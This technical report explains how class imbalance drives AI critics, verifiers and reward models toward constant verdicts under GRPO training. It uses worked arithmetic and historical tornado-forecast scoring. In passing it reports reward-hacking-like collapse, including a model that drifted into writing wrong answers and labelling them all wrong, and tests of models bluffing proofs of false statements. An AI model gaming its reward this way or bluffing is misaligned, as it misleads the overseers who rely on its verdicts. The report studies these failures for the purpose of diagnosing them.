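# Class imbalance and constant-answer policies in reward signals for rare-event judgments

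## Rare events, verdicts and constant policies

Many of the judgments people ask AI models to make are choices between two verdicts. A model may accept or reject a mathematical proof, answer or refuse a request, or raise an alarm about a software agent's log or let it pass. In many of these tasks, one verdict is right nearly all the time because the other is reserved for a rare event. Developers often train and grade such models by rewarding agreement with a known label, so a model can earn most of the reward by always giving the common verdict.

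Class imbalance means that one of two kinds of item is much more common in the data than the other. A judge that gives the same verdict to everything follows a constant policy. Collapse occurs when a model drifts toward such a policy during training.

This problem predates language models. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) try to predict cardiac arrest from hospital notes. Cardiac arrest occurs in about 1–4% of adult hospital stays, so a program that always predicted "no arrest" would be right at least 96% of the time but miss every arrest. For language models, accuracy is often also the training reward, so training can produce this useless policy.

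### A thousand items

Suppose that out of 1,000 items, such as proofs, requests or agent logs, 20 are flawed and 980 are sound. "Flawed" means only that a judge should flag the item, and "sound" that the judge should let it pass. A detector catches 16 of the 20 flawed items and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. It is right 16 + 882 = 898 times, which is fewer than the 980 times a judge would be right if it never flagged anything.

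| Judge | Flawed items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 980) | Right verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 16 | 98 | 898 |
| Never-flag | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| Always-flag | 20 | 980 | 20 |

The never-flag judge ranks higher on plain accuracy, getting 82 more items right than a detector that finds four flaws out of five. That ranking is correct if a missed flaw does no more harm than a false alarm. People who look for rare events seldom believe that, and the detector is already the better choice once a missed flaw does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

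A verdict has four possible outcomes. The judge can flag a flawed item (a catch, 16 in the example) or pass it (a false pass, 4), and it can flag a sound item (a false alarm, 98) or pass it (a correct pass, 882). Statistics textbooks call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, where "positive" means the thing the test looks for, here a flaw. Papers on mathematical reasoning often use "positive" for a correct answer instead, so the "true negative rate" in those papers is the share of flawed answers that the judge catches.

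Four rates follow from the counts. The base rate, or prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are flawed, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that fall on flawed items, here 16 of 114, or 14%.

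That last figure surprises people, since the detector did not look so bad a moment ago. The reason is that precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Bulgakov and Turchin give the general formula, which in the present terms reads:

precision = (π × catch rate) / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

When π is 2%, the numerator is 0.016 and false alarms add 0.098 to the denominator. As π approaches zero, precision shrinks too unless the false alarm rate is tiny.

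A constant policy's catch rate equals its false alarm rate. Both are 0% if it never flags and 100% if it always flags, so its verdict carries no information about the item. It can still score high on plain accuracy when one kind of item is rare, but not on scores that weigh the two kinds separately, such as balanced accuracy.

### Reward models, critics and step graders

A reward model learns to score another model's outputs, and developers use those scores as training rewards when no simple rule can check the outputs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used both rules and reward models to train R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, a compiler ran test cases. For general requests, they trained a helpfulness model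 on 66,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair preferred, and a safety model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Because every pair has exactly one preferred response, giving all responses the same score does not help the helpfulness model predict which response is preferred. With single labels, however, if nearly all the responses are safe, a model that always answers "safe" agrees with nearly all the labels.

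A critic or verifier is a model that reads an answer and says whether it is right, often with reasons. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that receives a problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and has to find the errors and award a grade from 0 to 7. Other verifiers end with a one-word verdict. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains one that writes an analysis and closes with "True" or "False". At test time it writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the solution's score is the share of "True" verdicts. Training usually rewards only the final verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a critique 0.7 points if its verdict matches the truth and nothing otherwise, because the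 steps inside a critique are hard to check. The paper acknowledges that a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time, and that a critique with bad reasons and a lucky verdict earns as much as a good one.

A process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole answer. This gives the trained model more feedback about where it went wrong, but it also changes the base rate of errors. Suppose a 20-step solution fails at one step. The answer is flawed, but if graders flag only the step where the error enters, the other 19 steps count as sound. A collection with as many flawed answers as sound ones can therefore have very few flawed steps.

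### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Much of the recent work on training critics and verifiers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to tell a good output from an ordinary one. An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to supply that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Guo and colleagues used 16.

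Each output then receives an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average measured in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely (*COPO*, 2025). To keep the change small, the method clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far in a single update, and adds a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed reference copy. When a process reward model supplies the rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores in the same way and credits each token with the sum of the scores for the steps that end at or after it.

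Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one flawed item, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Two critiques flag the item and six pass it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each flagging critique gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each passing critique about −0.58, which makes flagging more likely. On a sound item with the same split, the signs reverse, and each flagging critique gets about −1.73 and each passing critique about +0.58. The two updates are equally strong, but the pile of 1,000 holds 49 sound items for every flawed one, so the combined updates push a critic that cannot yet tell them apart toward passing items.

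If all eight critiques give the same verdict, they all earn the same reward and the advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard and for models whose outputs have lost variety. The advantage is zero even when the shared verdict is wrong, so a flawed item that the critic passes all eight times does nothing to correct the critic.

### Which class is rare

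Sound work is rare when a weak model faces hard problems, but flawed work becomes the rare class when a strong model does the work. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest of six proof problems, shows how quickly this can change. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), human experts marked proofs by eleven models on the 2025 problems. The seven lower-scoring models wrote 168 proofs, and only one earned full marks. If anything short of full marks counts as flawed, a judge that always flags is correct on 167 of the 168. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the marks on the 2026 problems and GPT-5.4 earned 95.2%. These figures include partial credit, so they are not shares of perfect proofs, but if graders deduct whole marks out of seven, at most about one in eight of GPT-5.5's proofs lost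 any marks.

The majority class can also flip between models answering the same questions. Dekoninck and colleagues run ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn from new research papers. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% correctly and DeepSeek V4.1 answered 43.9% correctly. The base rate of wrong answers is therefore 3.5% for a judge of Sol's answers and about 56% for a judge of DeepSeek's, so it makes little sense to give a benchmark's base rate without naming the model that produced the answers. The base rate can also change as a single model trains. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B, about 10% of its answers were correct early on and about 45% late in training, so the flawed share fell from roughly 90% to 55%.

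Violations are rare in ordinary traffic because most chatbot requests and most of an agent's work are routine. Fraud is also rare, and Bulgakov and Turchin cite a benchmark with real fraud rates of about 0.1%. Misconduct can be rare even when testers look for it. In BrokenArXiv, another test from Dekoninck and colleagues, models receive a false statement and a request to try to prove it. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses on the August edition claimed a proof, so the test produced no examples of that model bluffing that could be used to train a detector.

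The errors a constant policy makes depend on which class is rare. A verifier can score well by always answering "pass" when flawed items are rare, which lets the flawed ones through, or by always answering "flag" when sound items are rare, which wastes good work. The voting scheme in *Critique to Verify* illustrates the second problem. It weights each candidate answer by the verifier's score plus a small constant, which is meant to help correct answers win even when only a minority of samples reached them. If the verifier labels every answer "False", all the scores are zero and only the constant remains, so the scheme reduces to the majority vote it was meant to improve on.

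### Training data, evaluation data and use

Imbalance acts in three places, and a cure in one of them need not help in the others.

Class imbalance in the training data affects which policy earns the most reward. When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones in the data used by Yang, Guo and colleagues, reinforcement learning easily led to a verifier that tended to call every solution false. Developers can, in principle, choose this mix. Yang, Wang and colleagues keep one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and discard the rest. Developers lose this control when the model being trained also writes the answers it judges. In one such setup, Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques, and their model drifted into producing wrong answers, which is easy to do, and labelling all of them wrong.

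How informative a score is depends on the class balance of the evaluation data. A constant verdict scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items. Yang, Wang and colleagues balanced their critique test this way, although most of their training answers were wrong. On an imbalanced test, a constant verdict can beat a real judge. Petrov and colleagues tried OpenAI's o3-mini as an automatic grader of the olympiad proofs. Human experts had given the seven weaker models between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, and o3-mini's totals were 9 to 23 points higher. A grader that gave every proof zero would have been off by at most two points for these models.

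BrokenArXiv is an extreme case of class imbalance because all its statements are false. A model that always answers that it cannot prove the statement would score 66.7%, and no open model scores higher. Under the same scoring rule, a model that labels every statement false would get full marks. The test is sound as a measure of bluffing, but it cannot distinguish a model that recognises false statements from one that rejects everything.

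Nobody chooses the base rate in actual use. The detector from the running example has 85% accuracy and 89% precision on a balanced test, but its precision falls to 14% at a base rate of 2% and to below 1% at the fraud benchmark's 0.1%. These figures generously assume that the catch rate and the false alarm rate are the same in use as in the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, describes a verifier without access to reference answers whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking grew stronger. Its false alarms were concentrated on hard problems. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. Because a stronger model also makes fewer errors, a verifier of this kind receives fewer flawed answers and misses a larger share of them.

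## When a constant verdict earns the most reward, and how training reaches it

A judge can end up giving the same verdict in every case because that earns the most reward, or because training gets stuck there even though distinguishing between cases would earn more. The two causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies.

### The payoff window

Let a correct flag pay w, a correct pass pay 1 and a wrong verdict pay nothing. On average, never flagging earns 1 − π per item and always flagging earns πw. A detector earns

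π × w × catch rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate)

It beats never-flag if its catches bring in more than its false alarms lose, and it beats always-flag if its correct passes are worth more than the flaws it misses. Solving both conditions for w gives a window:

lower end = false alarm rate × (1 − π) / (catch rate × π)

upper end = (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − π) / ((1 − catch rate) × π)

The detector in the running example has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. At a base rate of 2%, the window runs from 6.125 to 220.5. The table gives the total reward on 1,000 items.

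| Pay for a correct flag (w) | Detector | Never-flag | Always-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 898 | 980 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,042 | 980 | 200 |
| 49 | 1,666 | 980 | 980 |
| 300 | 5,682 | 980 | 6,000 |

The two constant policies earn the same reward at w = 49. This is the class-balancing weight, (1 − π)/π, which makes the 20 flawed items worth as much in total as the 980 sound ones. It lies inside the window of every detector whose catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate, but the window is narrow for a poor detector, which most critics are when their training starts. With a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the window runs from 32.7 to 56.

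Penalties work the same way, because on each kind of item only the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong verdict matters. Giving a reward of 1 for any right verdict, 0 for a false alarm and −48 for a missed flaw is equivalent to setting w to 49.

The window moves with the base rate. For the example detector, w = 49 works at base rates between about 0.25% and 8.4%. Never flagging earns more below that range, and always flagging earns more above it. A reward of 1 for every right verdict (w = 1) has the same weakness. In the training run of Yang, Wang and colleagues, the flawed share fell from about 90% to 55%, which would have moved the example detector's window from 0.014–0.5 to 0.10–3.7. That reward would therefore have favoured always flagging early in the run and the detector later.

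### The cost threshold

Many judges can do more than sort items into two piles. Let q be the probability that an item is flawed, given everything the judge can see. Flagging it earns wq on average and passing it earns 1 − q, so the judge should flag when

q > 1 / (1 + w)

With equal rewards, the threshold is 50%. With w = 49, it is 2%, which is the base rate, so both verdicts have the same expected reward for a judge that has no information about the item.

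The example detector flags 114 items, of which 16 are flawed, so q is about 14% for a flagged item. It passes 886 items, of which 4 are flawed, so q is about 0.45% for a passed item. Its verdicts are worth following as long as the threshold falls between these two values, which gives a payoff window of w from 6.125 to 220.5.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, a language model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, and C. K. Chow published a version in 1970 for systems that may decline to answer. In 2001, Charles Elkan worked out the case where different errors carry different penalties. Bulgakov and Turchin summarise the practical advice from Elkan's work, which is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged, let it estimate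 probabilities, and apply the penalties only when using those probabilities to choose an action.

*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) states Chow's rule as a test of the strength of the evidence, with a threshold equal to the reward lost to a false alarm divided by the reward lost to a miss. With the base rate included and equal rewards, calling an item flawed in the running example requires evidence 49 times as likely to appear on a flawed item as on a sound one. The detector's flag is only 8 times as likely to appear on a flawed item (80% against 10%).

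### When never flagging is the right answer

A critic that never flags may have learned exactly what its developers rewarded. When every correct verdict earns the same reward, never flagging beats the example detector, and a stronger optimiser would only find that policy sooner. To beat it at the same catch rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% to below about 1.6%. Before blaming the learner, a developer should check whether the reward reflects how much a missed flaw matters. It probably doesn't if accuracy was used only because it was the default.

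Missing information has the same effect. Qian studies a specialist system that can either act on a task or hand it on for a fee, where acting on a rare task outside its competence is ruinous. Always handing tasks on guarantees survival, so Qian credits a policy only with what it earns above that constant baseline. If the system's information is too coarse to distinguish safe tasks from fatal ones, it must act on both at the same rate, and Chow's rule then prescribes one action for all of them. In this report's terms, the catch rate equals the false alarm rate and both ends of the payoff window meet at the class-balancing weight, so changing w only changes which constant policy earns the most reward.

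*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze experiment in which agents learned a constant choice that did not earn the most reward. An agent could try to reach a goal for a reward of 1, or walk down a clear passage to a safe square for 0.4. It got no reward if it hit a wall or ran out of time. The goal was reachable in every maze, so a competent agent would earn far more by going for it. But within a few updates, agents trained with either GRPO or RLOO, a close relative that does not divide by the standard deviation, went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes.

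Only a narrow range of rewards for the safe square worked. With RLOO, a reward of 0.1 drove use of the safe square toward zero, 0.2 kept some success but soon reached a plateau, and every tested value from 0.3 up produced collapse. Arora and colleagues observed that RLOO could learn a useful policy when the safe reward was below the agent's current success rate. An agent that had learned the mazes would earn more by heading for the goal, but training had to start with an agent that had not learned them and so earned more from the safe square.

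### Constant verdicts and constant probabilities

Supervised training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. On average, this loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. A model that has learned to separate items as the example detector does would therefore assign a 14% chance of a flaw to 114 items and 0.45% to the other 886.

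With the customary cutoff of 0.5, that model never flags anything, so its accuracy is 98%, the same as that of a model that reports 2% for every item. Their cross-entropy losses differ, at about 0.072 and 0.098 (in natural logarithms), so cross-entropy still rewards the more informative scores when accuracy at this cutoff does not. Only the informative model's verdict is degenerate, and lowering its cutoff to 2% recovers the whole detector without retraining. No cutoff can rescue the other model, because its probability is degenerate and every item has the same score. Checking the scores can therefore show whether a classifier that never flags anything is still useful.

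Reinforcement learning on verdicts pushes h, the chance that the model flags an item, toward 0 or 1. The expected reward is h × wq + (1 − h) × (1 − q), which is linear in h, so the best value is 0 or 1 unless q is exactly at the threshold. If correct flags and correct passes earn the same reward, h ends up near zero both for an item with a 14% chance of a flaw and for one with a 0.45% chance, whereas cross-entropy would have kept them apart. After such training, h is a poor estimate of the risk of a flaw, and a new cutoff on it may recover little. However, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activations could still separate the two classes after its verdicts had collapsed.

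### The push on one item

Bottman and Oblomkov derive the average effect on the verdict when GRPO samples n critiques of an item independently and subtracts the group average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

They work with the log-odds of flagging, log(h/(1 − h)). Making a flagging critique more likely raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − h, and making a passing one more likely lowers them in proportion to h. Each critique's contribution is weighted by its advantage. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms in h cancel and leave the total advantage of the flagging critiques. A group contains nh of those on average, and each one's expected advantage is (n − 1)/n × (1 − h) times the reward gap between the two verdicts. Multiplying gives

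expected push toward flagging = (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for flagging − average reward for passing)

The gap is +w on a flawed item and −1 on a sound one. With groups of eight and h = 0.25, the push is 1.31 times the gap in both cases.

Now take a critic that cannot yet tell the items apart, so that h is the same everywhere. Averaged over the batch, its push is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (πw − (1 − π))

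With equal rewards and a 2% base rate, the last bracket is −0.96, so the critic drifts toward passing everything. The drift disappears at w = 49, and at higher values of w the critic drifts toward flagging.

Between 6.125 and 49, the example detector would earn more than never-flag, but an untrained critic still drifts toward never-flag. Whether it ends up there depends on how quickly it learns to tell the items apart. The problem does not show in the reward curve, because the average reward rises during the drift. For example, when both kinds of correct verdict earn the same reward, an uninformed critic earns 0.74 per item if it flags a quarter of all items and 0.98 once it stops flagging.

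### How sound items silence the flags on flawed ones

The average over a batch would not matter if the model could set each verdict separately. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate parameter for every prompt does not collapse. If the pull toward the reference copy is weak enough, the policy settles on the side that Chow's rule prescribes for each prompt. Collapse happens only when the prompts share something, such as a bias toward one verdict.

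In a neural network nearly everything is shared. To first order, an update on one item changes the log-odds on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, which measures how far the two items pull the weights in the same direction. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the effect of one class on the other with the effect of a class on itself, and measured ratios between 0.89 and 1.03 in four models before reinforcement learning. At a ratio of 1, an update shifts all the verdicts almost alike. Flagging on flawed items then increases only if

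w × (sum of h(1 − h) over flawed items) > (sum of h(1 − h) over sound items)

For an uninformed critic this again requires w above 49. The required w falls as the critic becomes more confident about the sound items. If it flags each flawed item half the time and each sound item 1% of the time, the sums are 5 and 9.7, and any w above 1.9 is enough. A critic can therefore flag less at first and recover later, if it becomes confident about the sound items before it stops flagging the flawed ones.

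Che and colleagues tested this mechanism on question answering, where the constant policy is to abstain. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything lost reward on average. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

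In a control, they removed the reward updates from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that reward updates from one class can suppress the other. But they built the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training data meet them.

### Lock-in

Once a verdict is rare, the factor h(1 − h) makes it hard to bring back. The table shows the results for groups of eight with a reward gap of 1.

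| Chance of flagging (h) | Groups with both verdicts | Expected push, mean-centred | Expected push, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1.75 | 3.71 |
| 25% | 90% | 1.31 | 3.04 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.021 |

Only groups that contain both verdicts provide a signal. At h = 0.01, one pass over the 1,000 items produces such groups for about 76 sound items and one or two flawed ones.

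Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call unanimous groups silent and give their share as pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a right answer and n is the group size. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates recorded for a small Llama model. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at 64, 17% still would not. For a critic with h = 0.01, about 47% of groups of 64 would contain both verdicts, but these groups need eight times as many samples as groups of 8. At h = 0.001, only 6% of groups of 64 would contain both.

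*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input shrinks toward zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even if the average reward is far from its best value. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs to correct an input grows at least as fast as one over the squared standard deviation, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. For a verdict with a reward of 0 or 1, the squared standard deviation is h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model gives the right verdict. When h is small, making the right verdict ten times rarer therefore makes recovery take about ten times longer.

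In experiments on small image and text classifiers, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the model had given the right label almost no chance. Bad luck in sampling does not explain the failure, because there were so few labels that the gradient could be computed exactly. Supervised training quickly corrected the model's answers on the same inputs. The standard optimiser, Adam, does not help much, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these inputs contribute as small a share of it as before. On a reading task, higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output all failed to improve the training reward.

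These were small models by today's standards, and Razin and colleagues thought near-deterministic outputs were unlikely in language models outside extreme cases, which is reasonable for free text. But a critic whose reward depends on its final word can write eight different critiques that end in the same verdict and earn the same reward for each. Arora and colleagues prove a matching result for outcomes. As one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others.

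The penalty for leaving the reference copy is a weak safeguard here. Che and colleagues show that its pull on the verdict carries the same h(1 − h) factor as the reward signal, so the two fade together. The penalty is also small. If the reference copy flags 25% of items, never flagging adds about 0.29 to the penalty through the verdict. At the coefficients Che and colleagues describe as typical, 0.001 to 0.05, this lowers the reward by at most 0.014, while the uninformed critic gained 0.24 by giving up its flags.

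Lock-in is not always permanent. In Che and colleagues' single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed by update 10, stayed near one in ten thousand for roughly 6,000 updates, and recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900. The smaller model had not recovered by update 8,000. A developer who stopped either run after a few thousand updates would have seen no recovery.

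### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the critiques agree, so a single critique that disagrees in a group of eight gets a larger update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the increase at nearly threefold for groups of eight and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128.

This slows the lock-in but doesn't remove it. Unanimous groups still give no signal, and the last column of the table still falls almost in proportion to h once flags are rare. It also strengthens the push from both sound and flawed items. For the critic that flags flawed items half the time and sound ones 1% of the time, the total push from sound items with equal rewards is 1.9 times that from flawed items without the division and 2.7 times with it. The ratio rises because dividing favours items on which the critic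 is nearly unanimous.

The more serious effect is that w cancels out. In the earlier example, where two of eight critiques flagged a flawed item and a catch earned 1, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. If a catch earns 49, the mean and the standard deviation both grow 49-fold and the advantages stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in every group with exactly two reward values. Every mixed group from a critic rewarded only for its verdict is of this kind, so the weight has no effect under standard GRPO. A developer who sets w = 49 gets the updates for w = 1, which is outside the example detector's window.

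Che and colleagues reach the same conclusion for abstention. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, the division turns any penalty for a wrong answer into 1. With a designed penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but these updates encourage it to answer once it is 50% sure.

He and colleagues saw the consequence in training. They stated a required accuracy in each prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. Under standard GRPO, the curves for requirements of 10%, 50% and 90% almost coincided. They then kept the mean-centring, dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high requirements. With these changes, the model abstained on about 19% of questions at a requirement of 10% and about 49% at 90%. They scaled the rewards because, without the division, the largest payoffs can dominate the gradient and destabilise training.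 A critic with w = 49 runs the same risk, since each mixed group on a flawed item then contributes 49 times as much to the gradient as a similar group on a sound one.

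## Measures that a constant policy cannot satisfy

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado-forecasting experiment. From March to May he had stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into four counts.

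| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. The base rate was 1.8%, close to the 2% in the running example, and the constant policy has higher accuracy for the same reason.

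Yet Finley's forecasts were informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.85% of his all-clears. They are better than never warning if catching one tornado matters more than avoiding about 2.6 false alarms (72/28).

### Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert first proposed a ratio that gives no credit for correctly forecasting no tornado. It divides the hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado has no hits and scores zero, while Finley's forecasts score 28/123, or 0.228. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* used the same ratio for June 1885, when 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses gave 15%.

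But Gilbert saw that the ratio also depends on how common the event is. It is 0.966 for the "no tornado" forecasts. He therefore calculated how many hits the same number of random warnings would produce (100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8) and subtracted that number from both the numerator and the denominator. The result is 26.2/121.2, or 0.216, whether "tornado" or "no tornado" is treated as the event, and both constant policies score zero.

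The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce took another route later that year. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts, and a guesser who warns with the same probability r in all weathers makes the rest. Then

catch rate = i + (1 − i) × r

false alarm rate = (1 − i) × r

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i = catch rate − false alarm rate. Finley caught 54.9% of the tornadoes and raised false alarms on 2.6% of the other occasions, so Peirce gave him a score of 0.523. A constant policy and random guessing both score zero. William Youden published the same score in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, so many papers call it Youden's J.

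The mathematician M. H. Doolittle added two more indices. His first, which gave Finley 0.142, is the square of what is now called the Matthews correlation. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster who is wrong every time scores a perfect 1. In 1888 Doolittle also corrected Finley's percentage of right forecasts for chance and got 0.355, the value of the modern Cohen's kappa. He attached no scientific value to this result because he thought it a mistake to average over two such different kinds of forecast. He wrote that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Beh, in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, counts this exchange among the first serious attempts to measure how strongly two categories are associated.

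### Formulas and results

In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of catches, false passes, false alarms and correct passes, and N is their total.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Macro F1 | average of F1 and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) |
| Balanced accuracy | (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 |
| Peirce's score, or Youden's J | catch rate − false alarm rate |
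| g-mean squared | catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate) |
| Harmonic mean of class accuracies | 2 × catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate) / (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate, and macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for sound items. The chance agreement in kappa is the accuracy of a judge that flags the same share of items at random. For the running detector, which flags 11.4% of items, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.114 + 0.98 × 0.886, or 0.871.

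Two other measures need a numerical score for each item. The ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff for flagging moves. The area under it is the chance that a random flawed item gets a higher score than a random sound one, with ties counting half. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the catch rate. Average precision, a common way to compute the area under this curve, weights the precision at each cutoff by the extra share of flaws that cutoff catches.

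The next table applies all of these measures to the 1,000 items of the running example. For the two areas, a flag scores 1 and a pass scores 0.

| Score | Detector | Never-flag | Always-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Macro F1 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peirce's score | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| g-mean squared | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
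| Harmonic mean of class accuracies | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Of the measures compared here, only accuracy ranks a constant policy first. The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient gives zero divided by zero for a constant policy, and by convention this counts as zero.

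Peirce's score, Gilbert's corrected ratio, the Matthews correlation and kappa all reduce to fractions with the same numerator, TP × TN − FP × FN, which is zero for every constant policy at every base rate. Their denominators differ, so some of these scores change with the base rate. On a balanced test, the detector's Matthews correlation and kappa are both 0.70, the same as its Peirce score. At a base rate of 0.1%, they fall to 0.07 and 0.01, although the detector is no worse at telling flawed items from sound ones.

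Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against kappa for this reason when the task is to choose an AI judge. They add that kappa measures whether two annotators agree, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct labels are known.

Macro F1 gives less protection against constant policies than the table suggests. A constant policy has an F1 of zero on the class it never predicts, so its macro F1 stays below 0.5, but a useful detector can score even lower. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example detector gets 0.48 and the never-flag policy gets just under 0.50.

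The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, but it is computed from a classifier's scores rather than its verdicts. The calibrated model in the previous section has an area of 0.85 even though it never flags anything at the customary cutoff, so the area is a poor test of whether a classifier has collapsed. Many AI judges return only a verdict, and Collot and colleagues prefer Youden's J partly because it can be computed from verdicts alone.

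### When flaws are common, F1 rewards flagging everything

An always-flag judge catches every flaw, and its precision is the base rate. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The F1 score of an always-flag policy is only 0.04 when 2% of items are flawed, but it rises to 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. The example detector scores 0.84 at 50% and 0.88 at 90%, and always-flag overtakes it once about 78% of items are flawed, as can happen with a weak model's answers to hard problems. F1 does not count correct passes, so a judge that flags everything loses little when few items are sound, because it can raise only a few false alarms.

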